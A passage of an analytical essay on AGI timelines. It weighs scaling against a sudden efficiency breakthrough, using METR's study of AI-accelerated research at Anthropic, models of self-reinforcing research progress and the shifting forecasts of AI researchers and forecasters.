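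He expects training to take about a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, or 2 × 10²² operations. He says one gaming chip could do it, though at 10¹⁴ operations per second that would take six years. He expects researchers to use something like ten H100s for a couple of weeks. Running at a quarter of their top speed, those chips would need three months. They would need more than a year if training takes 10²³ operations, which is how many a brain performs in 30 years by his estimate of its speed. These corrections hardly matter to his argument, because even the longer run would cost only about $215,000, which tens of thousands of groups could afford.

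Byrnes also thinks that getting to superintelligence from a method that looks irrelevant might take at most 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario based on language models, puts the figure in the millions. He argues that a language model gets human abilities quickly by imitating human text, but then has trouble going further. A brain-like system would start from nothing, as AlphaZero did, so most of the work would be in reaching human level.

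No brain-like system has come close to this. A convincing early sign would be a small model that learned a language and then a trade from roughly as much experience as a child gets. But Byrnes expects almost no warning, so his forecast is hard to test in advance.

### From the brain to an algorithm

The general argument behind Byrnes's forecast has four steps:

1. The human brain is generally intelligent.
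2. It runs on about 20 watts and learns from little data.
3. So a far more efficient learning algorithm than today's exists.
4. So people may find it soon.

The premise about generality is sound. No single person can do every job, but nearly the same brain design learns all of them.

The brain does run on only 20 watts, but that reflects its hardware more than its algorithm. Counting the power for its share of cooling and networking, an H100 performs about 6 × 10¹¹ operations per joule at top speed. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, it gets nearly 90 times as many from each joule. Over Carlsmith's whole range of plausible speeds, the brain could be anywhere from about as efficient as the chip to nearly 9,000 times as efficient. A better algorithm running on ordinary chips would not have that advantage. The small number of examples people need is much stronger evidence that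 a better algorithm exists, since the difference between people and today's AI systems remains large after allowing for what people get from their senses and from evolution.

This suggests that a better algorithm exists. The algorithm might suit neurons better than chips, but a programmer who understood it wouldn't have to copy the neurons. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* compares this to imitating the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at 3 megahertz. A perfectly faithful imitation needed a 3-gigahertz PC, but imitations good enough to play ran on PCs at 25 megahertz.

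The last step is the weakest, because people can know that something exists without knowing how long it will take to find. Carlsmith makes a related point in his report for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), describing training as a way to get software that people wouldn't know how to write. Byrnes himself says that dozens of theories of the cortex disagree, and that decades of work and billions of dollars have produced only toy models.

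Byrnes replies that the algorithm must be fairly simple, since it fits in the genome. But simple things can be hard to find. Nobody can guess a 20-character password, even though it is short, because a nearly right guess works no better than a completely wrong one. Researchers find an algorithm much faster if half-right versions already do something impressive. He expects that half-right versions won't, which is why he thinks the breakthrough would be so sudden. That should also make the search slower, since researchers would get few signs that they were on the right track.

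His estimate is "probably 5 to 25 years", and he stresses that nobody knows. In 2025 he pointed out that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis despite a large prize, though a simple proof might exist. Seventeen months later, Levent Alpöge published a proof made with Claude's help, as *Understanding AI* reported. Old problems can be solved suddenly, but this proof was enormously long.

### How long until the next big idea?

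Scott Alexander's 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, replies to people who think AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. He tries to estimate the wait for one without any theory of intelligence, by asking how big the new idea has to be and when the last one that big appeared. The transformer appeared nine years before the essay, and modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, appeared sixteen years before it.

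He then applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on. If a years have passed since the last advance, the chance of waiting more than t further years is

a / (a + t)

The formula follows if today is a random moment in the gap between two advances. The fraction of the gap already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The remaining wait exceeds t when that fraction is below a/(a + t), which has probability a/(a + t). After nine years, the chance of waiting more than three more years is 9/12, so the chance of an advance within three years is 25%. The last column of the table instead assumes that advances arrive at a constant rate of one every eleven years, the rate estimated earlier for hundredfold gains.

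| Advance within | 9 years since the last | 16 years since the last | Constant rate, one in 11 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 25% | 16% | 24% |
| 5 years | 36% | 24% | 37% |
| 10 years | 53% | 38% | 60% |
| 20 years | 69% | 56% | 84% |

Alexander's list of landmarks allows a rough test of the rule. The multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network with several layers, dates from 1967, and the next landmark is from 2010. In 1976, nine years after the perceptron, the rule would also have given a 25% chance of an advance within three years, but the next one took 34. Over the whole gap, though, the rule did well. From 1999 onwards, the next advance came within a third of the time already elapsed, and those years make up a quarter of the gap, as the rule predicts.

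But this would be true of a gap of any length, so the rule's good record is no evidence for it. The rule's reliability now depends on whether 2026 is a typical year. Alexander thinks advances should now come sooner, because there are far more researchers than before. Yet he also argues that the leading laboratories won't risk pursuing new paradigms while language models keep improving, which would delay the next one.

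The answer also depends on which advance counts as the last comparable one. Alexander's list ends with reasoning models in 2024. If AGI needs only one more idea of that size, the rule gives a 25% chance that it arrives within eight months. If AGI needs an idea as big as the multi-layer perceptron, the period for a 25% chance is about 20 years. The next big advance may also not be the one that AGI needs. If only one in three would be enough, the 25% falls to about 8%.

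His main conclusion still holds. Someone who believes that AGI needs a new paradigm has no good reason to be confident that it is decades away. But the 25% is a way of expressing ignorance, not a measured rate.

### Who would build it first?

A better method could still appear first in a very large system. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, and Alexander says most of that time was spent scaling up. Laboratories now have the computers, so they could give a promising method enormous amounts of compute almost at once. If language models stopped improving, he expects a few months of confusion while laboratories tried existing proposals, after which they would scale up whatever worked. Then today's systems would not have been enough for AGI, but the first AGI would still be large and expensive.

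New methods also tend to start out inefficient. In a reply to Byrnes, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that an early version might need a thousand times as much compute as a human lifetime. If a lifetime is 10²³ operations, the early version would need 10²⁶, and a large laboratory already has enough compute for that. If the method then became three times as efficient each year, it would take more than six years before a group with ten chips could run it. Greenblatt also expects developers to combine a new method with language models, which would make the change more gradual. In Go, AlphaGo learned from human games before AlphaZero learned to play without them.

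Small groups have made breakthroughs before. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet on two gaming chips in under a week, and it easily won the field's main image-recognition contest. Byrnes notes that people run far more experiments on small computers than on giant ones. A university group or startup that found a method that made much better use of compute might push it to human level on the machines it already had, without first adapting it for a huge cluster or looking for investors. Large companies may not be looking very hard for such methods. Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, left to found a startup called Core Automation and told an interviewer that this kind of fundamental research was no longer possible at OpenAI.

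For a basement group to reach AGI first, its method would have to work well on very little compute almost from the start, and the group would have to finish before a laboratory copied the method. AlexNet had no rival with a thousand times its computing power, and Google hired its creators within months. A new kind of AGI is more likely to come from a large laboratory, or from a well-funded startup like Ineffable or AMI. If a startup needed 10²⁵ operations, the final training run would cost about $22 million, which is a fiftieth of what Grok 4's cost and about a hundred times what Byrnes's basement would need.

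## Whether AI will find the breakthrough first

A large model that falls short of AGI might still be very good at AI research. Scaling could then lead to an efficiency breakthrough before it leads to AGI, contrary to the scale-up view. The breakthrough could come from OpenAI or Anthropic rather than a startup or basement group, if they had thousands of copies of a current model work on designing its replacement.

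AI would have to find the breakthrough before ordinary scaling reaches AGI. If finding it takes the full range of human ability, any model that could do so would already be an AGI. But much AI research consists of lowering a number that a program can check, and models do best at that kind of work. They could become excellent at it years before they can do other human jobs, such as running a hospital ward.

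### METR's study of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research comes from METR. From mid-August to late October 2026, a small team studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to conclusions quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal index, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

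METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Part of the acceleration may therefore be Anthropic catching up with its rivals, as Naam argues. METR says one reason its estimate could be too high is that Anthropic's growth was unusually slow from 2023 to 2025. OpenAI's figures show a much smaller change. Frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of the Epoch index, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 a year since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

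METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* argues that hiring, new data or a single research advance may have started it but can't explain why it has lasted. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On that estimate, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, then without that help it would be about 1.2 times what it was before.

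Outsiders can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. METR says the public has to rely on its judgment more than it would like.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This conflicts with METR's account less than it seems to, because METR ruled out only training compute, and a company that triples its spending on agents also gets more help from AI.

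METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks", which a program or a language model can grade. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR warns that it could be overstating the acceleration if messier work has not sped up as well. This caveat matters here because choosing a new research direction is messy work. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Anthropic's staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people, with only some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

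### What the agents do, and who has the ideas

OpenAI's November 2026 update, *Research acceleration*, reports that agents completed an estimated 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000.

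OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers gave the agents. If researchers learn what agents are good at, the success rate rises even when the agents stay the same.

By Anthropic's own measure, Claude leads 26% of the company's research and development work. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, and that this research could plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year. But the remaining work may be harder to automate, and the 26% figure doesn't show how much of the work Claude leads is inventing new network designs and how much is tasks like watching training runs.

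Estimates of how much the agents help researchers differ widely. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that this increase implies a researcher's output has more than doubled if code quality has not changed, and notes that some colleagues disagree. Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

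OpenAI's survey suggests a smaller effect. The company asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team with agents and 60% of its people is worth as much as the full team without agents, the agents make each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive. A twelvefold gain would justify giving up 92% of the team. The gap is large enough to make the twelvefold figure doubtful, even though the two companies use different models and people may be reluctant to give up colleagues, even hypothetically.

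The source of new ideas matters most for an efficiency breakthrough. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Two months later, for GPT-6.2 Astra, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training stages and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

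These are a few people's recollections of two models, but they suggest that AI has begun to contribute ideas to pretraining, where a new learning method would have the largest effect.

### When progress feeds on itself

Cunningham and colleagues set out what it would take for AI-assisted research to keep accelerating without outside help. In their model, better algorithms raise algorithmic efficiency (A), which raises model capability (C). More capable models add to research effort (R), which also includes human researchers and compute for experiments. More research effort then finds better algorithms, and the loop repeats. Training compute (T) also raises capability, but the basic condition for continued acceleration assumes it stays fixed.

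Progress in AI capabilities accelerates by itself if

r × s × k > 1

where

- r is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R
- s is the proportional increase in R from one more point on the Epoch index
- k is the number of index points gained when A rises by a factor of e, about 2.7

Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year, so Cunningham's team sets r at 1. At this value, ideas get harder to find, so after efficiency has tripled, a laboratory needs three times the research effort to triple it again in the same time. The team estimates k at about 6.5 from the past relation between compute and index scores. The condition then requires s to exceed about 0.15, which means each new index point has to raise research effort by at least about 15%.

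Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9% per point. Anthropic engineers reported a fourfold gain from Claude in the spring of 2026, when Claude's score was about 16 points higher than when the first coding agents appeared. That works out to a compounded gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham's team think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, but also that the effect per point has been increasing.

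The table shows one case below the threshold and one above it. Both cases assume that the number of people and the amount of each kind of compute stay fixed, that the pace of progress is proportional to research effort, and that the first tripling of efficiency takes a year.

| | 9% more effort per point | 20% more effort per point |
|---|---|---|
| Index points gained when efficiency triples | 7.1 | 7.1 |
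| Research effort multiplies by | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Effort needed to keep the same pace | 3 | 3 |
| Time for the second tripling | 19 months | 10 months |
| Time for the third | 31 months | 8 months |

In the first case, AI nearly doubles the research effort, but the remaining ideas are three times as hard to find, so progress slows. In the second, each tripling comes sooner than the last. If nothing changed, the model would reach infinite efficiency in less than six years, which only means some limit would have to stop the acceleration before then.

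A weaker loop still speeds up progress if people and compute keep growing as before. With r at 1, a loop of strength x eventually multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − x). The 9% case has a strength of 0.56 and would make progress about 2.3 times as fast. A loop of strength 0.5 would double the pace and then hold it there, so METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic is compatible with a loop well below the threshold. Showing that the acceleration was sustaining itself would require the pace to keep rising while outside inputs grew no faster than before.

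### Ideas still need experiments

AI can propose and program new training methods faster than a laboratory can test them, because testing takes compute. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in its Anthropic study or see the unredacted report, uses this to estimate how much AI must be helping in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra starts from the doubled pace. Since training compute is growing no faster than before, she infers that better algorithms account for the whole increase and must be arriving about two to three times as fast.

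She then assumes that research labour and experiments matter equally:

pace of algorithmic progress = √(labour × compute for experiments)

If compute for experiments stays the same, tripling the pace of progress requires nine times the labour. Her range for the gain in pace therefore implies a fourfold to ninefold gain in labour. She raises this to about tenfold because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Her figure is close to the staff's own estimate of 12 but far above the 1.7 implied by OpenAI's survey. Either Anthropic's agents are far more useful than OpenAI's, or less of the acceleration comes from AI than METR believes, or labour contributes more to progress than the formula implies.

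If labour cannot replace experiments at all, extra AI researchers will mostly wait for test results. Cunningham and colleagues report that the one attempt to measure how well labour can replace experiments was inconclusive. METR saw no sign that a shortage of compute for experiments would hold Anthropic back within a year, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

The larger the experiments have to be, the more they limit the search. At the rental prices used earlier, a training run of 10¹⁹ operations costs about $22, while one of 10²⁵ costs about $22 million. A laboratory could test a million ideas at the smaller size for the price of one test at the larger. Recognizing a method that depends on scale would cost far more, so AI is most likely to find methods whose benefits show up in small models. Such a method could also weaken the scale-up view the most, since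 small groups could use it too.

AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic regularly tests how much faster a model can make a piece of training code, and that the speedup rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview in less than a year. But if a research project spends half its time on work that AI makes 52 times faster and half on work that AI can't help with, the whole project goes less than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates until the work that AI hasn't sped up takes nearly all the time.

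They think it plausible that agents will be good at improving benchmark scores but poor at finding the major advances that would let models learn efficiently in new settings. Progress on measurable work could then accelerate for some time without producing AGI. But they also suggest that a system pursuing higher scores might come across a much more sample-efficient algorithm that updates its own parameters while in use. That would let models learn lastingly from experience, the ability they most clearly lack today, and it might also be an efficiency breakthrough.

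### Pachocki's avalanche

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki argues that discussions of automated research usually focus on how many researchers AI can replace and pay too little attention to pretraining. He thinks AI could cause a sudden change just by finding better pretraining algorithms, and that "an avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" is conceivable as soon as 2027.

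Pachocki argues by analogy with mathematics, where OpenAI's models suddenly began to solve one open problem after another. He concedes that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does, but says researchers have often missed simple insights for years. Chinchilla's correction of earlier advice on model size is a good example. Gundlach estimates that it cut the compute needed at 2023 scale by a factor of 3.7. A model that could read every paper and repeat every doubtful experiment might well find other mistakes of that size.

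The analogy is weakest on verification. A computer can easily check a finished proof, which then stays correct, whereas a training method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. OpenAI also has little evidence of an avalanche so far, since Pachocki credits automation with only a smaller part of the steep fall in its models' loss in 2026.

An avalanche of AI-found improvements would not necessarily include an efficiency breakthrough, which has to be a single change. If AI found four independent 3.7-fold savings in a year, together they would cut the cost of AGI 187-fold. That would still be an accumulation of smaller improvements, as the scale-up view expects, though a much faster one. The scale-up view could then be wrong that the first AGI will be very large and expensive, but right that it will come from small steps.

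AI could also make a single large advance more likely. The past rate was one hundredfold saving in eleven years. If AI doubled that rate, the chance of another within five years would rise from 37% to 60%. If AI increased it tenfold, the chance would reach 60% within one year. But METR's doubling refers to measured progress on well-specified tasks, and nobody has shown that rare ideas are arriving faster.

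### Naam's case against rapid self-improvement

Naam also uses the gap he finds between benchmarks and real research to argue against rapid self-improvement. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for vague instructions and faulty tools. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives task lengths 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. The original *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI automates its own research, overestimates the task lengths by more than a hundredfold.

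The 16-minute figure is consistent with a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours. OpenAI's success rate falls only from 46% to 35% when tasks become twice as long, and an S-shaped curve through those two points reaches 80% at about 16 minutes. Agents sometimes complete long tasks, but even on short ones they fail too often for anyone to leave them unsupervised.

This is strong evidence against AI soon running a laboratory without people, but weaker evidence against AI finding a breakthrough. Someone looking for a better algorithm can fail thousands of times if a small experiment is enough to identify the one success, and people can do the parts that agents get wrong. An agent that is right once in a thousand tries could therefore be extremely valuable in such a search, even though it would be useless as an employee.

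Naam would still be right about the speed of self-improvement if the hard part turned out to be recognizing a good idea. Infobae reports that some OpenAI researchers told the company its agents lack "research taste" and produce sloppy work that people must check closely before running anything at a larger scale. More ideas would then require more checking, and the number of people who can do it grows slowly.

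### What would separate them

The most direct test is to train an old design and a new one with equal compute and publish the results. Public estimates of algorithmic progress mostly fall between threefold and sixfold a year. If the gain between late 2026 and late 2027 were thirtyfold or more, mostly from AI's ideas, that would be the avalanche Pachocki describes. Laboratories could also test each change separately to see whether any one approached a hundredfold gain. If the overall gain stayed near the earlier range despite far more work by AI agents, Naam's position would look much stronger.

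Naam's own measure, the length of tasks that agents at OpenAI complete 80% of the time, provides another test. To match the pace of METR's original benchmark trend, it would have to double every four months, from 16 minutes in October 2026 to more than two hours by October 2027. If it was still under 30 minutes by then, agents would be improving much more slowly in real research than on benchmarks. But a breakthrough could arrive even if agents were improving that slowly, so the results of training experiments should count for more.

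Anthropic's rate of improvement will also be easier to interpret after another year. If AI assistance is the main cause, the rate should rise again as the models improve, and other leading laboratories should show a similar acceleration. If Anthropic was mostly catching up, its progress should slow towards OpenAI's rate. Higher spending on agents and more lines of code would fit either explanation.

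## What researchers and forecasters expect

People who doubt the scale-up view often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers. In the results, published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Since then, several prominent forecasters have moved their dates for AGI much closer. The survey and the forecasts can both be right, because the survey was about a method and most of the forecasts are about dates.

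### What the AAAI survey asked

AAAI (2025) ran the survey for a report by 24 experienced researchers, and 475 people answered. About 20% were students. Most respondents (67%) were affiliated mainly with academia and 19% with corporate research, and just over half were in North America. AAAI published a short summary of the answers on each topic. The one on AGI quotes the phrase about scaling up current approaches but gives no date by which they would have to succeed.

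Respondents chose which topics to answer. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI. If the share for AGI was in that range, the 76% is a share of about 150 to 260 people. Random error would then be five to seven points either way, which still leaves a clear majority. Self-selection is a bigger worry. Among those who answered on reasoning, 62% thought that symbolic techniques must make up at least half of any system that reasons at a human level. That view is close to Gary Marcus's and very different from the approach the leading laboratories take to building their models.

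The wording also differs from the scale-up view, which includes many small algorithmic improvements. Someone who expects AGI from a giant network and five more years of ordinary refinements could reasonably have answered "unlikely", because scaling up an approach means leaving it otherwise unchanged. Press reports narrowed the claim further. TechSpot described it as doubt about adding more computing power and data to current models, which leaves out better training methods. So the 76% is probably an upper limit on the share of respondents who reject the scale-up view.

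The answers are also old. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new, and TechSpot reported that researchers said the returns on scaling were diminishing. Since then, OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen more in one year than in the previous three.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) is a newer publication but doesn't help much. It reports answers from 4,260 researchers, and the team believes it is the largest survey of the field. But the researchers answered in June and July 2024, so their opinions are probably older than those in AAAI's survey. The team also avoided asking for predictions because they thought such questions hide how uncertain and divided scientists are.

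*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, still relied in early 2026 on a large 2023 survey for its dates. The survey's median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, that date was 2060. When the 2023 question was about the full automation of labour instead, the median date was 2116. Part of that 69-year gap may be the time it takes to put machines to work, but its size suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast.

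### How the dates have moved

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, has revised his published AI forecasts several times. In the project's *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, AI speeds up its own development in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. By January 2026 the team had pushed its forecasts back to the early 2030s for fully autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*. Within about three months, the project had moved Kokotajlo's own median forecast for automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

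The latest change in forecasts came on 10 November 2026, after METR's study of Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The term means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, a co-author whose forecast was then the earliest in the group, had given this only a 50% chance before 2029. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes the group's estimate of a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

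Dwarkesh Patel has shortened his forecast for AGI. In July 2025 he gave it a 60% chance of arriving by 2040 (Limitless Podcast). In October 2026 he thought systems that match people in every cognitive domain were a couple of years away (Hot Air, *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?*, 2026). A month later he predicted that AI would equal the best human experts in every field by 2030 (The Long Game, *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*). He also thought it might match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, or possibly a couple of months (Buntz, *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*). He gave AI's rapid advance in mathematics as a major reason.

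Paul Christiano, who put the chance of "prosaic AGI" above 10% in 2016, now gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence could arrive within a year if nobody slows down, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Shane Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at 65% in late November, up from his earlier 50%. But in a debate Patel published two days later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median for full automation. Forecasts still vary widely, even among people who follow the same evidence closely.

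### A date is not a method

Sarma's team calls the question of whether scaling is enough "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting". It sorts many experts into two camps. "Scaling maximalists" expect AGI by the early 2030s, and "paradigm shift advocates" expect it from the mid-2030s to the 2050s or beyond. The team allows for mixed views, and some of the most important people hold them.

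Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two or three years but gives only about even odds that scaling alone will be enough. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects researchers to find a new architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on its predecessors. Based on Gundlach's estimates of the transformer's efficiency gains, another step that large would be an efficiency breakthrough or close to one. If the new architecture came before AGI, the last claim of the scale-up view would be false, although OpenAI would presumably use the architecture to train a very large model.

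Erdil, by contrast, has argued that progress depends heavily on growing compute, which takes years to build, so his late date doesn't imply that he thinks a different method is needed.

The AI Futures forecast also gives less support to the scale-up view than its early date for AGI suggests. The group expects AI to surpass human researchers before it masters the rest of white-collar work. In between, automated researchers could find a far more efficient method, and the first AGI might then result more from that discovery than from scale.

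### A race between two routes

A simple calculation shows how the two routes compete. Suppose that in every year before AGI arrives, scaling has a chance p of producing it and an efficiency breakthrough has a chance q of leading to it. If neither happens, the race starts again the next year with the same chances. Only the first year in which something happens matters, so the chance that scaling comes first is

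p(1 − q) / (p + q − pq)

If scaling has an illustrative 15% chance of producing AGI each year and a breakthrough has an independent 5% chance, then the probability that AGI, when it arrives, comes from scaling without a breakthrough is 0.1425/0.1925, or 74%. The 5% is plausible. One hundredfold saving every eleven years is about 9% a year, so 5% assumes that a little over half of such savings would be enough for AGI.

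| Scaling, per year | Breakthrough, per year | Scaling first | Breakthrough first | Both in the same year | Even odds of AGI within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5% | 74% | 22% | 4% | 3.2 years |
| 15% | 15% | 46% | 46% | 8% | 2.1 years |
| 30% | 10% | 73% | 19% | 8% | 1.5 years |

In the second row, AI's contribution to research triples the chance of a breakthrough but doesn't help scaling, which makes the odds even. In the third, it doubles both, which may be more realistic because AI would also help find the small improvements that scaling relies on. AGI then arrives much sooner, but the odds of which route gets there first hardly change. Evidence that AI is speeding up research, such as METR's, is therefore a good reason to expect AGI sooner but a much weaker reason to favor either route.

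In reality, the chances would change over time. The chance that scaling produces AGI should rise while training runs grow through the range where AGI seems most likely, then fall if money runs short around 2028 or 2029. The chance of a breakthrough probably rises as AI gets better at research. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson concludes that AI is already speeding up AI research much more than he had realised, and that the effect is growing faster than he had expected.

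Each year without AGI also lowers the probability that scaling can work at all. With Hassabis's even odds that scaling can work, and a 30% chance each year that it produces AGI if it can, the chance in the first year is 15%, as before. After four years without AGI, the probability that scaling can work has fallen from 50% to 19%, and its yearly chance of producing AGI to about 6%. If the breakthrough still has a 5% chance each year, it comes first 55% of the time, compared with 22% when scaling's chance stays at 15% every year. Doubt about whether scaling can work therefore affects which comes first far more than the first-year chance suggests.

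The two routes are also not independent. They draw on the same computers, researchers and investors, so a pause or a financial crash would delay both. A larger model may produce the breakthrough, and a laboratory that hears of a rival's breakthrough will add it to its own large model. The first AGI could easily come from both routes at once, but the formula can only attribute it to one.

### How much weight the opinions deserve

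Company leaders have an incentive to say that AGI is near because they need investors to pay for the next generation of models. Sarma's team points out that the firms spending the most often make the boldest forecasts, so their spending isn't independent evidence for those forecasts. Critics have interests too. Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton lead companies that will succeed only if other methods work, and most of AAAI's respondents are academics, who can rarely afford frontier training runs. O'Donovan's team advises scepticism towards anyone with a financial or political stake in a technology, but applying that advice strictly would exclude nearly everyone who has seen the best unreleased models.

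Inside knowledge is valuable, but outsiders often can't check it. Patel told an interviewer that someone at Anthropic expected AI to beat people at AI research within nine months. When he asked for the evidence, the person said they couldn't talk about it.

Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, because it has not arrived. Sarma's team cites an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI, which found that experts did no better than non-experts. Forecasters also tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they made the prediction, though the data behind that pattern are limited.

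Shorter-term predictions have proved both too optimistic and too pessimistic. In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. He says this happened at Anthropic but concedes that it has not happened everywhere, and Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, calls the prediction clearly wrong. Also in March 2025, Anthropic officially forecast AI that would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expressed doubt about this forecast at the time. AI may now meet that standard in mathematics, but nobody has shown that it does in biology or engineering, which are also on Anthropic's list. By February 2026, Amodei put the chance of such systems within ten years at 90% and thought they might well come much sooner.

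Other forecasters underestimated AI progress. In a 2025 survey that Sarma's team cites, a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30%. OpenAI solved one in September 2026. If the chance is spread evenly over the years, the first forecast implies about 10% a year and the second about 2%, so a success this early was more than four times as likely under the first. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's own staff had not expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

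Kokotajlo has one of the better forecasting records. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, he described the next five years of AI, and Scott Alexander judges in Astral Codex Ten that he got most of it right. Alexander was not a neutral judge, since he was working on *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022, and he predicted a wave of AI propaganda that had not appeared by 2025. His record covers gradual progress, not the arrival of AGI, and his dates for superintelligence have since swung by more than five years in each direction. Naam thinks the current forecasts are badly wrong but says the forecasters have often been "stunningly accurate".

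Several forecasters changed their views in November 2026, and much of that change traces back to one METR report. Lifland's group names the report as its biggest single source, and Davidson was also responding to it. The report studied only one company, and Anthropic redacted some of the key findings. Together, the forecasters' changes should count as little more than one piece of evidence.

Opinions about method deserve somewhat more weight, because people with opposing interests partly agree. Hassabis and Altman run laboratories that have spent heavily on scaling, while AAAI's respondents mostly work at institutions that can't afford to. Yet Hassabis gives scaling alone at most an even chance of producing AGI, Altman expects another major architecture, and most of the respondents doubted that current approaches would be enough.
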